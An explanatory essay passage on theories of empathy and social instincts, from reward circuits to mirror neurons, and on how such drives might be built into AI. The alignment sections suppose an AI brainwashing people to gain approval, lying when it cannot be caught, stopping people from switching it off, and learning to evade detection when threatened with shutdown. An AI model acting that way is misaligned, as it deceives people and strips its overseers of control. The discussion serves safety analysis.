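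A commenter on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* thought this would make cheating too easy. The commenter argued that trying to convince yourself a friend is happy should activate much the same patterns as believing it, so people could feel good all day by pretending. Byrnes replied that beliefs have to fit the evidence. Someone at a desk in Boston, for example, can't just decide to believe he is scuba-diving off Madagascar. Byrnes also doubts that pretending and believing overlap in the way that matters, but he said he couldn't explain why without revealing details of brain algorithms that he wants to keep private, so others can't check that part of his answer.

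### The compassion/spite circuit

Nadia's brain has now registered that Tom is in pain, but she doesn't yet have a motive to do anything about it. Byrnes's proposed compassion/spite circuit adds two signals. One represents whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and it sets the sign of the response. The other is Nadia's own physiological arousal, which rises when an encounter seems important and sets the size. Roughly:

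reward = f × a × p

Here p is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, f runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and a is arousal. Byrnes thinks the real relationship is more complicated, because very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed.

Tom has broken his wrist, so p is −0.4. He is an old friend and the fall was alarming, so f and a are both 1. Nadia's own reward function therefore penalises her with a reward of −0.4. She now wants his pain to stop, and a plan such as driving him to hospital appeals to her because she expects it to help.

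Suppose instead that Tom is the man who got her sacked. Everything up to the read-out happens as before, and p is still −0.4. But f is now −1, so the reward is +0.4 and she enjoys seeing him fall. If she had only glimpsed the fall from a passing bus, with a at 0.1, her sympathy or glee would have been a tenth as strong.

Byrnes and Millidge both assume that the codes for one's own pain and another's overlap, but they disagree about whether an actual penalty follows. In Millidge's account, the learned reward model gives Tom's pain a value of −0.4 because it resembles Nadia's own, but no penalty follows. If nothing else happens, the reward prediction error is 0 − (−0.4) = +0.4, which pushes the value back towards zero. In Byrnes's account, a penalty of −0.4 does follow, so the error is zero and the value lasts. *Social drives 1*, a follow-up from November 2025, gives the example of a spider.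 People stay nervous with their eyes closed because the predictor makes the brain issue a real penalty even for a spider they only believe is there. If only the sight of a spider carried a penalty, they would learn to solve the problem by closing their eyes.

In Byrnes's account, other circuits mostly determine who counts as a friend. He suggests that we form good and bad associations with people as we do with a sweater or a computer, so someone who feeds you when you're hungry moves towards "friend". By analogy with hunger, he guesses that two groups of neurons represent friend and enemy and inhibit each other. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, he says that as far as he knows, scientists haven't yet discovered these neurons. This is a serious gap because the signal that decides between kindness and cruelty is among the parts of his account with the least evidence.

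*Social drives 1* also describes several ways the circuit can fail to respond. Nadia might not look at Tom, or she might see him as a kind of object or automaton. She might class him as an enemy, or as too unimportant to raise her pulse, or she might persuade herself that he's fine. Because sympathy with someone in pain is unpleasant, she has a motive to do any of these things. Byrnes gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example. He finds it more puzzling that people ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests they do so because they like to think of themselves as compassionate, because anxiety holds their attention, and because of love and other drives.

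This view explains the onlookers better than overlap alone does, but it is as hard to test as Millidge's idea of suppressed empathy. Testing it will be much easier if somebody finds the neurons in these circuits.

### Why the same circuit would make people want to be liked

The circuit responds most strongly when Tom catches Nadia's eye, turns to face her or says "hey", and at those moments he is usually thinking about her. So although the circuit can't detect what Tom's feelings are about, much of the pleasure that her brain rewards is his pleasure at seeing or hearing *her*. In Byrnes's account, the same circuit leads her over the years to want Tom to be happy and to want him to be pleased with her.

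The 2025 follow-ups divide the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

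In this scheme, Approval Reward is meant to explain a lot, including pride, the pursuit of status and obedience to social norms. Imagined approval can also trigger it, so people can take pride in something nobody will ever see.

Byrnes used to think that the more people admire someone, the more they want that person to admire them. He now thinks this desire depends on how much seems to be at stake, which is why a boss's praise can be thrilling even if you only mildly like the boss. His nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him. In June 2026 Byrnes added a notice to his older post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading.

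One reader doubted that Approval Reward could explain why people punish those who break norms. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so something else must have started the custom. Byrnes accepted the point and proposed an earlier stage. In his example, Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice begins to treat her as an enemy. He suggests that everyone learns from such conflicts that anger shows what a person cares about, and that people can then use anger to impress others. Byrnes hasn't worked out in detail how Beth's behaviour would change Alice's friend-or-enemy signal.

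### How sure Byrnes is

He is less confident about the later steps of his argument. He calls the two subsystems, the inborn detectors, and the short-term predictors "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and learning and about the read-out of other people's feelings. The compassion/spite circuit and the other specific drives are more speculative, and he describes them as oversimplified at best.

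He is a good deal less sure where any of this happens in the brain.

| Part of the mechanism | Where Byrnes would look | How sure he is |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn detectors of people | Brainstem, including the superior colliculus for vision and the inferior colliculus for sound | Fairly sure, though a neighbouring area may do some of the visual work |
| Social attention reflex | A small cell group in the front part of the hypothalamus | A guess |
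| Most short-term predictors | Amygdala, lateral septum or part of the nucleus accumbens | Thinks so, but hasn't pinned it down |
| Predictor that finds concepts of feelings | Medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, insula or elsewhere | "I really don't know" |
| Friend-or-enemy signal | Probably the medial hypothalamus | Doesn't know |
| Arousal | Locus coeruleus, a brainstem group of about 30,000 neurons | Thinks so |

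The theory is still changing. In May 2026 he rewrote the sections on gated learning and the read-out to remove what he called errors and "muddled thinking". The basic idea stayed the same, but the example he had used to explain why learning needs a gate turned out to be about a different problem.

### Putting the drives into a machine

If Byrnes is right, the designers of a brain-like AI will have to write concern for people into its reward function. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines that the programmers of a callous brain-like AI ask him what code to write. He would start from Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the two rewards that apply to enemies, so f in the formula above would never go below zero.

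Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that wanted only to maximise pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward prevents such behaviour in humans by making people take pride in being decent and in respecting what others want. But he finds its effects hard to predict, especially in combination with sympathy.

Byrnes describes several ways the plan could fail. The AI might care as little about humans as most humans care about bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. It might also want approval in a way that brainwashing us would satisfy, and an AI much more powerful than we are could do that. Byrnes admits that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught, which a superintelligence might never have to worry about. He argues both sides and concludes that a motive like honesty can survive a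 huge difference in power, but only if it rests on pride in being honest, and that this doesn't happen automatically.

He tentatively favours a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would enjoy working out what is true and would tell people even when they didn't want to hear it. He isn't optimistic, and describes the work as a search for plans that seem merely "doomed" as opposed to "super-doomed". He also warns that human drives normally develop in a human body and culture, at human speed, and might produce different results in a machine.

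Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has proposed a different drive. At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, he argued that people won't be able to keep a much smarter AI submissive, and that developers should try to give it maternal instincts. A baby and its mother are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He thought an AI that cared for us this way wouldn't want to remove the instinct, because it wouldn't want us to die. But he said he didn't know how to build such an AI.

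Hinton's proposal therefore leaves Byrnes's problem unsolved. A maternal instinct needs an object, so the designer must find a signal the AI can use to recognize the baby. Human parents respond to cues such as crying and a baby's face, but crude cues can misfire badly, as with the gosling that follows a boot. Parents also often overrule their children for the children's own good. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency.

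### What would refute it

Byrnes makes a broad claim, that concern for others needs an inborn reward for it, and a narrow one, that the compassion/spite circuit supplies this reward in humans. The broad claim would be doubtful if a brain-like learner, trained with nothing about others in its reward function, kept helping them long after it had ample chance to learn that helping lowered its reward. The claim would be nearly as doubtful if an animal that grew up without working social circuits in its hypothalamus and brainstem still helped its companions.

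Byrnes's and Millidge's theories both require the brain to use the same code for one's own pain and another's, so evidence of that overlap wouldn't show which is right. They differ over whether a real reward or penalty follows and whether learning pauses at the moment of the read-out. Recordings that showed the relevant predictors still learning from other people's feelings would count against Byrnes's mechanism. An inborn social reaction to what another person sees or believes would also count against it, because the channel he proposes carries only feelings.

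He also suggests that researchers locate the brainstem cells that detect faces, trace where their outputs go, and test each target as a candidate for the social attention reflex. A complete map of a mouse brain, which he thinks is years rather than decades away, would make the search easier.

The broad claim could be true even if the narrow one is false. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only one they feel friendly towards, which is what the compassion/spite circuit would produce. But Byrnes points out a much simpler possible explanation, that rats squeak in a particular way when they're happy and other rats find the squeak rewarding. In that case, rats would help one another because of an inborn reward, without reading each other's feelings.

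## The view that it needs a vulnerable body or a social upbringing

Some researchers think concern for others starts with having a body that can be harmed. Others think people learn much of it from whoever raises them. A rat that frees a trapped companion could be trapped itself, and it grew up among other rats, so it meets both conditions. If either group of researchers is right, an exact copy of a newborn's brain running on a computer could still care about nobody.

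### Something to lose

A human body sweats or shivers to stay close to 37°C. This is an example of homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body's internal conditions compatible with life. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) proposed building machines on the same principle. AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio asked whose goals these were. Their machine's own overriding goal would be to keep itself going.

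Some proponents of the vulnerable-body view regard feelings as the way the body's state shows up in the mind. A machine that monitored its own condition might acquire something equivalent, and with it a reason to care about what it does. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* summarizes the proposal as a robot that can sense danger to its own existence and needs feelings to avoid it.

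A toy reward function shows what this gives the machine:

reward = D(before) − D(after), where D = |h − h\*|

Here h is the robot's battery charge, h\* is the healthy level and D is the distance between them. If h\* is 100 and the robot recharges from 60 to 90, D falls from 40 to 10 and the reward is 30. Things can now go well or badly for the robot. But the formula doesn't include any other robot's battery, so the robot's reward stays the same if its neighbour's battery runs flat.

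Damasio has since applied the idea to concern for others. According to Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Damasio's group at the University of Southern California worries that chatbots are being trained to act like human sociopaths, who can learn to recognise other people's feelings and say the right thing while feeling little concern. Developers teach a chatbot much the same skill when they train it to predict emotions and produce sympathetic replies, and the chatbot lacks even the sociopath's fear of what might happen to him. Damasio thinks an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". He would give it internal variables that represent its health, which bad actions would disrupt and good actions would stabilise.

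Somebody then has to decide which actions are bad and connect them to those variables. In the toy example, the designer could add the neighbour's battery, k:

D = |h − h\*| + c·|k − k\*|

When c is 1, a neighbour's flat battery is as bad for the robot as its own. In the simulations in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), agents helped only when they had a link of this kind, and not when they could merely observe a partner's state. But having a battery that can run flat does not make c greater than zero. A designer who sets c to 1 has written concern for others into the reward function, as Byrnes recommends.

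### From self-preservation to care

Damasio and nine colleagues also make a more ambitious argument in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani et al., 2025). They try to get from self-preservation to care without building in a link between the two. They start with an agent that is part of the world it acts on, so events can damage its senses, its limbs or its way of making decisions. The agent can also die permanently, whereas in most reinforcement learning an agent that dies starts again, as in a video game.

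Such an agent should want to keep its options open. The technical term is empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect which future states come about. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given time. A robot that could be in any of eight places a minute from now has 3 bits of empowerment. If it loses a wheel and can reach only two of them, it has 1 bit. If it is beyond repair, it can reach only one state and has 0 bits.

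Other agents can widen or narrow these options. Suppose a large rescue robot lifts beams in a collapsed building while a small one crawls through the gaps. If the small robot breaks down, the large one can get less done, so it has a reason to repair the small one. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect that agents that depend on each other enough will do better over long periods by protecting each other's options than by restricting them.

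This is a sound reason to cooperate, but Christov-Moore and colleagues themselves describe such help as instrumentally valuable. Like the good treatment of the packers in Byrnes's warehouse, the help could stop as soon as the large robot had a crawling arm of its own.

They also suggest a less calculating way for concern to arise. An agent has to learn where it ends and the world begins, and it may do so partly by noticing what it can predict and coordinate with. A partner who reliably coordinates with it could become part of its model of itself, and its care for itself would then extend to the partner. They suggest that this is why social animals take so quickly to others who mimic them. But parents usually love their newborn baby even though it coordinates with nobody. Also, a violinist may think of her violin as part of herself and look after it carefully without supposing that it has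 any interests. An AI that included people in its model of itself in that way might maintain us without respecting what we want.

Another problem is that a machine that wants to survive has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Crable makes the related point that threatening to shut down an AI for bad behaviour might only teach it to avoid detection. Making a machine vulnerable without giving it concern for others could therefore be worse than doing neither.

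Psychopaths have mortal bodies and can suffer, yet they lack concern for others, so a vulnerable body isn't enough to produce it. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, says that AI lacks emotions like guilt and compassion because it isn't sentient, whereas psychopaths are sentient and lack them anyway. But she also cites a 2016 study in which psychopaths tolerated more pain than other people, and this tolerance was associated with indifference to the pain of others. That suggests feeling one's own pain may contribute to concern for others, although a single underlying difference could cause both the tolerance and the indifference.

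On this view, an AI with nothing to lose could at best fake sympathy. The best reply is that wanting someone else not to get hurt doesn't logically require being able to get hurt yourself. A designer could write another person's pain into the reward function as a penalty. A defender of the view could answer that the machine still has to recognise the pain. In Byrnes's learning rule, for example, Nadia's predictor learns what pain is from her own. If her pain signal were always zero, w would never rise above zero, and Tom's cry would produce no response. So an AI may well need some bad states of its own to recognise them in others. But those states could be variables in software, in an AI that has no body and cannot die.

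### Learning to wince

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks even Nadia's wince is learned. In *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), Heyes uses "empathy" to mean a feeling that matches someone else's and is caused by it, which is close to affect sharing. She separates an automatic system, which produces the matching feeling, from the slower, controlled processes people use to interpret it and decide what to do. Her main claim is that the automatic system consists of learned associations, formed by the same general process by which a dog learns to salivate at a bell.

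A baby hears herself cry whenever she is upset, so she comes to link the sound with the feeling, and later another baby's crying can bring on the feeling. Faces are harder to link with feelings because she can't see her own. Heyes thinks other people help her learn these links in two ways. Carers imitate babies, so a baby who feels sad often sees a sad face looking back. People also react to the same events together, as when a football fan feels disappointed while everyone around him is wincing. A dog and its owner both jump at a loud bang, and shared reactions like this may be how they come to catch each other's moods.

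Babies get a great deal of this training. In the studies Heyes cites, Western infants spend about 65 per cent of their waking hours face to face with carers. During that time, baby and carer match each other's behaviour about once a minute, and in 79 per cent of cases the carer is imitating the baby. A baby who is awake ten hours a day is therefore imitated roughly 300 times a day.

Newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, which many psychologists take as a sign of inborn empathy. In their first three days, they cry more at this sound than at equally loud white noise or the cries of a baby chimpanzee. Heyes replies that by then they have heard themselves cry many times and could have learned the response. If they did, the cries most like their own should trigger it best. Newborns do react more to other newborns than to older babies, and in one experiment they reacted more to recordings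 of themselves than to other newborns. Another experiment found the opposite, perhaps because the babies had heard their own cries only 30 seconds earlier, while the other newborns' cries were new to them. A crude inborn detector could also respond more strongly to newborn cries, but it is hard to see why it would have evolved to respond most to the baby's own voice.

Rats and mice freeze when they see another animal get an electric shock, but only if they have been shocked themselves. This fits Heyes's theory, but it also fits the vulnerability view and Byrnes's predictor, because in all three the observer must have felt pain itself.

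Her most striking evidence comes from a 1982 experiment in which Englis and colleagues paired another person's distress with something pleasant for the adult participants. After only 16 trials, participants responded with indifference or in ways the researchers described as "envious" and "sadistic". An inborn reaction ought to be harder to reverse, though people do learn to enjoy chillies despite an inborn dislike of the burn. Byrnes could also say that the read-out of distress stayed the same and that the training made participants see the other person less as a friend and more as an enemy.

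The theory also offers an alternative to Millidge's view that animals empathise more with familiar companions because of overlapping codes. Cage mates have been frightened together, so they have had more chances to learn each other's signals. Heyes thinks mirror neurons also acquire their properties through this kind of learning.

All of this is about sharing a feeling. In Heyes's account, the controlled processes that follow may lead someone to comfort the other person or to make things worse. Her theory of matching doesn't explain why anybody would prefer to comfort them.

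### Attachment first, customs later

The philosopher Patricia Churchland offers an explanation of that preference. *The Neurobiological Platform for Moral Values* (Churchland, 2015) describes morality as the product of four brain processes: caring, learning local customs, recognising what others feel and want, and solving social problems. Hormones support caring, which develops in the young as a result of parental care. People learn customs through imitation, trial and error, and others' approval and disapproval. According to a biographical note, Churchland hypothesises that attachment is "the neural platform" for the moral norms people learn after birth.

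Like Damasio, she starts with self-preservation. According to the Gifford Archives' summary of one of her lectures, the brain uses pleasure and pain to look after its owner, and the hormone oxytocin extends this care to others. Evolution therefore supplied the link that the toy robot lacked. In Undark's *On Neuroscience and Morality*, she supports the theory with the social lives of other primates, the stable customs of hunter-gatherers and research on oxytocin. She is cautious about the oxytocin research, at least in humans, and co-wrote a 2013 paper asking whether the human data can be trusted.

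Her account is compatible with Byrnes's inborn circuits and with Millidge's later emphasis on culture. It may also help explain why onlookers tolerated slavery. If attachment leads people to care about a few others, and custom largely determines how far that care should extend, then people devoted to their own children could have grown up seeing nothing wrong with owning other people's children.

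### Children without carers

Romanian institutions came close to raising children without carers, which no experiment could ethically do. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project randomly assigned half of a group of 136 children from these institutions, whose average age was 22 months, to high-quality foster care. In *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015) assessed 95 of the 136 at about age 12, along with 50 children who had never lived in an institution, for callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and little concern for others.

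Children who had lived in institutions had more of these traits. Among the boys, those who had gone to foster families had fewer than those assigned to the usual care. The effect seemed to come from how well carers responded when a child was distressed, and their warmth didn't explain it. Because the project assigned children to foster care or the usual care at random, the difference between those groups is unlikely to come from their genes. Heyes also cites a finding that the children of depressed mothers are imitated less and show less empathy. That is weaker evidence, because those children also share their mothers' genes.

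The trial's result isn't overwhelming. For boys and girls together, average scores didn't differ significantly between the two arms (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023, *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*). The clear difference was at the high end, where children in the usual care were 7.2 times more likely to score above a cut-off. The paper's review of 22 studies found raised levels of callous traits in children who had lived in care, but the two studies that examined time in care found no significant link. Many children who have lived in care show normal empathy for their age.

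The trial also doesn't show whether good care builds concern or protects it. Pasalich and colleagues describe evidence that some callous children are emotionally reactive but have learned to suppress their feelings after abuse or neglect. If so, deprivation may have suppressed a capacity that was already there. The result fits Churchland's emphasis on attachment more directly than it fits Heyes's theory of matching, because responding to a crying child is different from imitating one.

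### What twins add

Researchers can estimate the influence of genes by comparing identical twins, who have nearly all their genes in common, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. A rough formula is:

heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

In *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood*, parents' ratings of their twins' empathy correlated at 0.75 for identical pairs and 0.42 for fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference gives an estimate that genetic differences account for about two-thirds (0.66) of the variation. Using a fuller model, the researchers attributed 59% of the variation to genetic differences and 15% to the environment the twins shared. For prosocial behaviour, they attributed 45% to genetic differences and none to the shared environment.

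Parents may exaggerate how alike identical twins are, but direct observation also suggests that genes influence empathy. In *The developmental origins of a disposition toward empathy* (2008), adults pretended to hurt themselves in front of 409 pairs of twins. As the twins grew from 14 to 36 months old, genetic effects on their responses increased and the effects of shared environment decreased.

Heritability studies seem to count against Heyes's claim that we learn to share others' emotions. A meta-analysis, *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* (2020), put heritability at 48.3 per cent for sharing emotions but only 26.9 per cent for understanding them. *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition* (Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues, 2019) found no sign of heritability in how seven-year-old twins identified emotions from faces and voices.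 Reading others' feelings therefore seems to depend more on experience than sharing them does.

Heyes has a good answer. Heritability measures how much genes explain the differences between people, so a heritable trait can still be learned. French children all learn French from other people, yet genes could explain much of the difference in how well they speak it. If nearly every baby in a twin study has a carer who smiles back, imitation could be essential to acquiring the trait and still explain almost none of the variation. She adds that the usual tests mix several abilities, so genes might affect interest in people or control of emotion, while the matching itself is learned from experience. Twin studies make it unlikely that ordinary differences between families matter much, but conditions in Romanian institutions were far outside that range.

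### Bringing up a machine

Heyes's theory predicts that a brain-like AI raised without carers would not catch our feelings, even if it could name them. Her preferred counterexample to nativism, the view that empathy is innate, is a robot baby whose human carer imitated its facial expressions. The robot learned to associate each of the carer's expressions with its own internal state at the time. Afterwards it responded to laughter, smiles and frowns with matching expressions and states. The best reply is that engineers could install those associations directly, or copy them from one trained machine to the next, so an AI may not need a childhood to share feelings, though it would still need a reason to help.

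Churchland's account predicts that an AI without attachment could learn our customs but would lack the caring they normally build on. But language models have picked up a good deal of human decency by imitating text, as Byrnes accepts, without a carer to attach to. Decency would be harder to instil in a brain-like AI that learned mainly from rewards. If its reward function didn't respond to praise or disapproval, even devoted carers might teach it what they wanted without getting it to care.

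## Whether mirror neurons produce empathy

Sutskever mentioned mirror neurons when he argued that an AI might come to care about other sentient beings, and Millidge predicted that artificial agents would develop similar units. Researchers discovered mirror neurons while studying how monkeys pick things up, and most of what is known about them still concerns movement. Popular accounts have nonetheless attributed human empathy to them since the early 2000s.

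### What the Parma group recorded

In the summer of 1991, Vittorio Gallese and his adviser Giacomo Rizzolatti, at the University of Parma, were recording from neurons in area F5 of macaque monkeys' brains. This area is part of the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements. The researchers already knew that some cells there fired both when a monkey picked up an object and when it only looked at the object. According to Nautilus' *A Closer Look at the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024), Gallese then picked up some objects to show a monkey before the experiment formally began, and the cells fired as if the monkey had grasped the objects itself.

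The group described the cells in 1992 and named them mirror neurons in 1996. In their most detailed early study, 17 per cent of the F5 cells they sampled were mirror neurons, and about half of those responded mainly to one type of action, most often grasping. In about 30 per cent of mirror neurons, the match between observed and performed actions extended to how the hand moved. Such a cell might fire when the monkey took a raisin between finger and thumb, and again when it saw someone else use the same grip.

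To rule out the possibility that the cells were responding to tiny movements the monkey made while it watched, the group recorded from its hand and mouth muscles and from the hand area of the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. They found no response in either. The cells didn't respond to the sight of food, faces, or a hand miming a grasp with nothing in it. They also didn't respond to gestures with emotional meaning, which is a problem for the theory that they produce empathy.

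Later studies found that some mirror neurons also respond to tools or moving objects. Researchers have also found mirror neurons in the parietal cortex, which is further back in the brain, and in the primary motor cortex.

### From grasping to empathy

The Parma group proposed that mirror neurons let a monkey understand what others are doing. When the monkey sees a hand close around a peanut, its own plan for grasping becomes active. It knows from experience what that plan leads to, so it knows what the other individual is doing.

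Further experiments suggested that the cells responded to more than how a movement looked. More than half of the mirror neurons tested still fired when a hand reached behind a screen where the monkey had earlier seen an object. About 15 per cent responded to the sound of an action alone, such as a peanut shell cracking. Some cells in the parietal cortex fired when the monkey, or a person it was watching, grasped food to eat it, but not when they grasped it in the same way to put it in a container.

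Marco Iacoboni and colleagues extended the claim to human intentions in *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System* (2005). They showed 23 people a hand grasping something, either against no background or in a scene that suggested a purpose, such as drinking or cleaning up. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, showed more activity in premotor mirror areas when people saw the grasp in a scene than when they saw the grasp or the scene alone. The team concluded that these areas help us understand other people's intentions, and that the motor system does this automatically.

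Mirror neurons seemed to offer an explanation for empathy too. If seeing someone grasp an object activates the observer's plan for grasping, seeing someone smile might activate the plan for smiling and some of the feeling that goes with it. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran predicted that mirror neurons would do for psychology what DNA had done for biology. In *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted 307 articles on mirror neurons published in 2013, the peak year.

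*Mirror neurons 30 years later* (2022), by Bonini, Rotunno, Gallese and colleagues, defends the idea. They note that the amygdala, insula and cingulate cortex are active both when people have emotions and when they see them in others. Children with Moebius syndrome, who are born unable to make facial expressions, process other people's expressions differently, and healthy people get worse at recognising emotions when something stops their own faces from moving. Bonini and colleagues conclude that sharing a feeling depends more on inner bodily reactions, such as changes in arousal, than on copying facial movements.

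This is reasonable evidence that one's own expressions help in reading other people's, but much weaker evidence about caring for them. Bonini and colleagues say that a reaction needn't match what the other person feels. Someone lying injured on the ground may arouse sympathy if he is a passer-by hurt by a criminal, or rage if he is a killer shot by the police. They also say that nobody knows whether the emotional areas of the human brain contain populations of neurons that selectively represent one's own emotions, other people's or both.

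### Hickok's objections

Gregory Hickok, a cognitive scientist who studies speech, wrote the best-known critique, *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* (2009). His main complaint was that nobody had tested the theory in monkeys. If monkeys use F5 to understand grasping, disabling F5 should impair that understanding. Researchers had disabled F5 and found that the monkeys grasped badly, but no one had reported any effect on their understanding of what they saw.

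Rizzolatti and his colleague Laila Craighero had already argued that such a test wasn't feasible, because the mirror system lies in several areas across both hemispheres, the brain has other ways to recognise actions, and damage to the whole system would cause wider problems. Hickok answered that a monkey that grasped badly but still understood grasping would count against the theory, however far the system extends. Rizzolatti and Craighero's argument also weakens the original claim, because if the brain has other ways to recognise actions, mirror neurons may not be necessary for it.

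Hickok also offered a simpler explanation of mirror neurons. F5 contains other neurons that fire when the monkey sees a graspable object. Hardly anyone thinks these give the monkey its understanding of what a cup is, since they link the sight of an object to a suitable movement. Mirror neurons could link the sight of an action to a movement in the same way. They would then respond to the sound of a cracking shell only because the monkey had learned to associate the sound with the action, and they could respond when a screen hides the object because the monkey remembers that it is there.

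Extending the theory from monkeys to people raised further problems. Early papers cited patients with brain damage who couldn't recognise mimed actions, although monkey mirror neurons don't respond to mime. Others used mirror neurons to explain imitation, although adult macaques have mirror neurons and don't imitate. Hickok's clearest test was speech. If the same mechanism were used to produce and understand speech, damage to it should impair both, but he collected studies in which damage to speech-production areas left comprehension intact.

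His argument is strong against the claim that we understand actions only by running our own motor plans, but weaker against the claim that running them helps modestly. Bonini and colleagues cite experiments in which magnetic stimulation of the hand area of the premotor cortex made people less accurate at recognising mimed hand actions, and stimulation of the lip area did the same for mouth actions.

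### What mirror areas contribute

Heyes and the psychologist Caroline Catmur reviewed a decade of such work in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (2021). They found that mirror areas help with low-level processing of other people's actions, such as telling one grip from another, but not with working out their intentions. They also found strong evidence that these areas help people copy body movements, and compelling evidence that the motor system helps listeners tell speech sounds apart in noise. Researchers had tried and failed to support the "broken mirror" theory, which blames autism on faulty mirroring.

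Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022) separated actions from intentions more carefully in a later experiment, *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*. They showed 36 people still pictures of hands miming actions, each with a phrase for what the hand was doing, such as "to turn", or why, such as "to open". People judged whether the phrase fitted. On each trial, magnetic pulses briefly disrupted either the left inferior frontal gyrus (a mirror area) or a control site at the top of the head.

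Compared with pulses to the control site, pulses to the mirror area slowed people's judgements about hands by about 97 milliseconds and their judgements in a similar task with household appliances by about 39 milliseconds. The pulses slowed judgements of both actions and intentions, but how much they disrupted someone's judgements of intentions depended on how much they disrupted that person's judgements of actions. You would expect this if people have to see that a hand is turning something before they can work out that it is opening a jar. When the team ran the task in a scanner, mirror areas responded while people identified actions. Identifying intentions produced an additional response in areas used for mentalising, but not in mirror areas.

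Thompson and colleagues also found a flaw in Iacoboni's experiment. The scenes that suggested an intention didn't contain the same number of objects as the comparison pictures. Motor areas respond to objects that people could pick up, so the extra activity may have been a response to objects such as the teacups rather than to the intention.

Some results point the other way. *Understanding intentions from actions*, a commentary, describes a study in which people judged from an actor's movements whether he was trying to deceive them. They got worse at this when magnetic pulses disrupted the inferior frontal gyrus, but not when the pulses disrupted an area used for mentalising. But the truthful and deceptive movements differed slightly in form, so the pulses may have made it harder to see the difference. In *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"* (2014),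 Catmur had raised a similar objection to an earlier experiment, in which disrupting the premotor cortex impaired a simple matching task as much as tasks that also required people to understand a goal.

### Learning to mirror, and to counter-mirror

*Where do mirror neurons come from?* (Heyes, 2010) argues that mirror neurons are more likely a by-product of associative learning than an adaptation for understanding others. When a monkey watches its own hand grasp something, visual cells and motor cells are active at the same time. This strengthens the connections between them until the sight of a grasping hand, even someone else's, can activate the motor cells. Heyes also uses associative learning to explain how babies come to share feelings.

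It isn't enough for the two events to happen close together. One must also predict the other, which psychologists often measure as:

contingency = P(seen | done) − P(seen | not done)

If a baby sees a smile 60 per cent of the time when she smiles and 10 per cent of the time when she doesn't, the contingency (the difference between the two rates) is 0.5, and she can learn to link smiling with seeing a smile. If everyone around her smiled 60 per cent of the time whatever she did, the contingency would be zero and she would not learn the link. This is why Heyes stresses being imitated, looking in mirrors and moving in time with others, as in dancing.

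The theory predicts that the opposite experience will produce the opposite response. Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes tested this in people in 2007. Normally, watching someone's index finger move makes the muscle that moves your own index finger slightly easier to activate, and the same goes for the little finger. In what is called counter-mirror training, people practised moving their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and the other way round. Afterwards, seeing an index finger move had more effect on the little-finger muscle. An inborn mechanism for matching other people's actions shouldn't be so easy to reverse. Heyes told BrainFacts, in *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research*, that it's "very easy to make mirror neurons" and very easy to stop them working as mirror neurons.

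The experiment shows that learning can override the usual match in adults. It doesn't prove that learning created the match, since people can also learn to suppress inborn reflexes. Bonini and colleagues suspect that genes guide the process. They cite a monkey whose medial frontal cortex lacked the neurons that respond to others' actions, which are common there in other monkeys. This monkey had a genetic variant that isn't known to impair associative learning. They think the question will stay open at least until someone records single neurons very early in development.

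If Heyes is right, a learning machine could acquire mirror units from ordinary experience. A robot that watched its own gripper and worked alongside other robots would get the correlated input it needs. But this learning rule strengthens any association between what the robot sees and what it does. The robot could just as easily learn to step back when another reaches for a battery, or to grab the battery first, and nothing in the rule would make it value the other robot's success.

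### Mirror activity and empathy scores

If mirror neurons produce empathy, people with stronger mirror responses should have more of it. Researchers in one study scanned people's brains while they performed actions and while they listened to the sounds of similar actions. According to *The body in language, the language beyond the body* (2026), differences in mirror activity explained about 40 per cent of the variation in scores on an empathy questionnaire. That would be a large share if the result held up.

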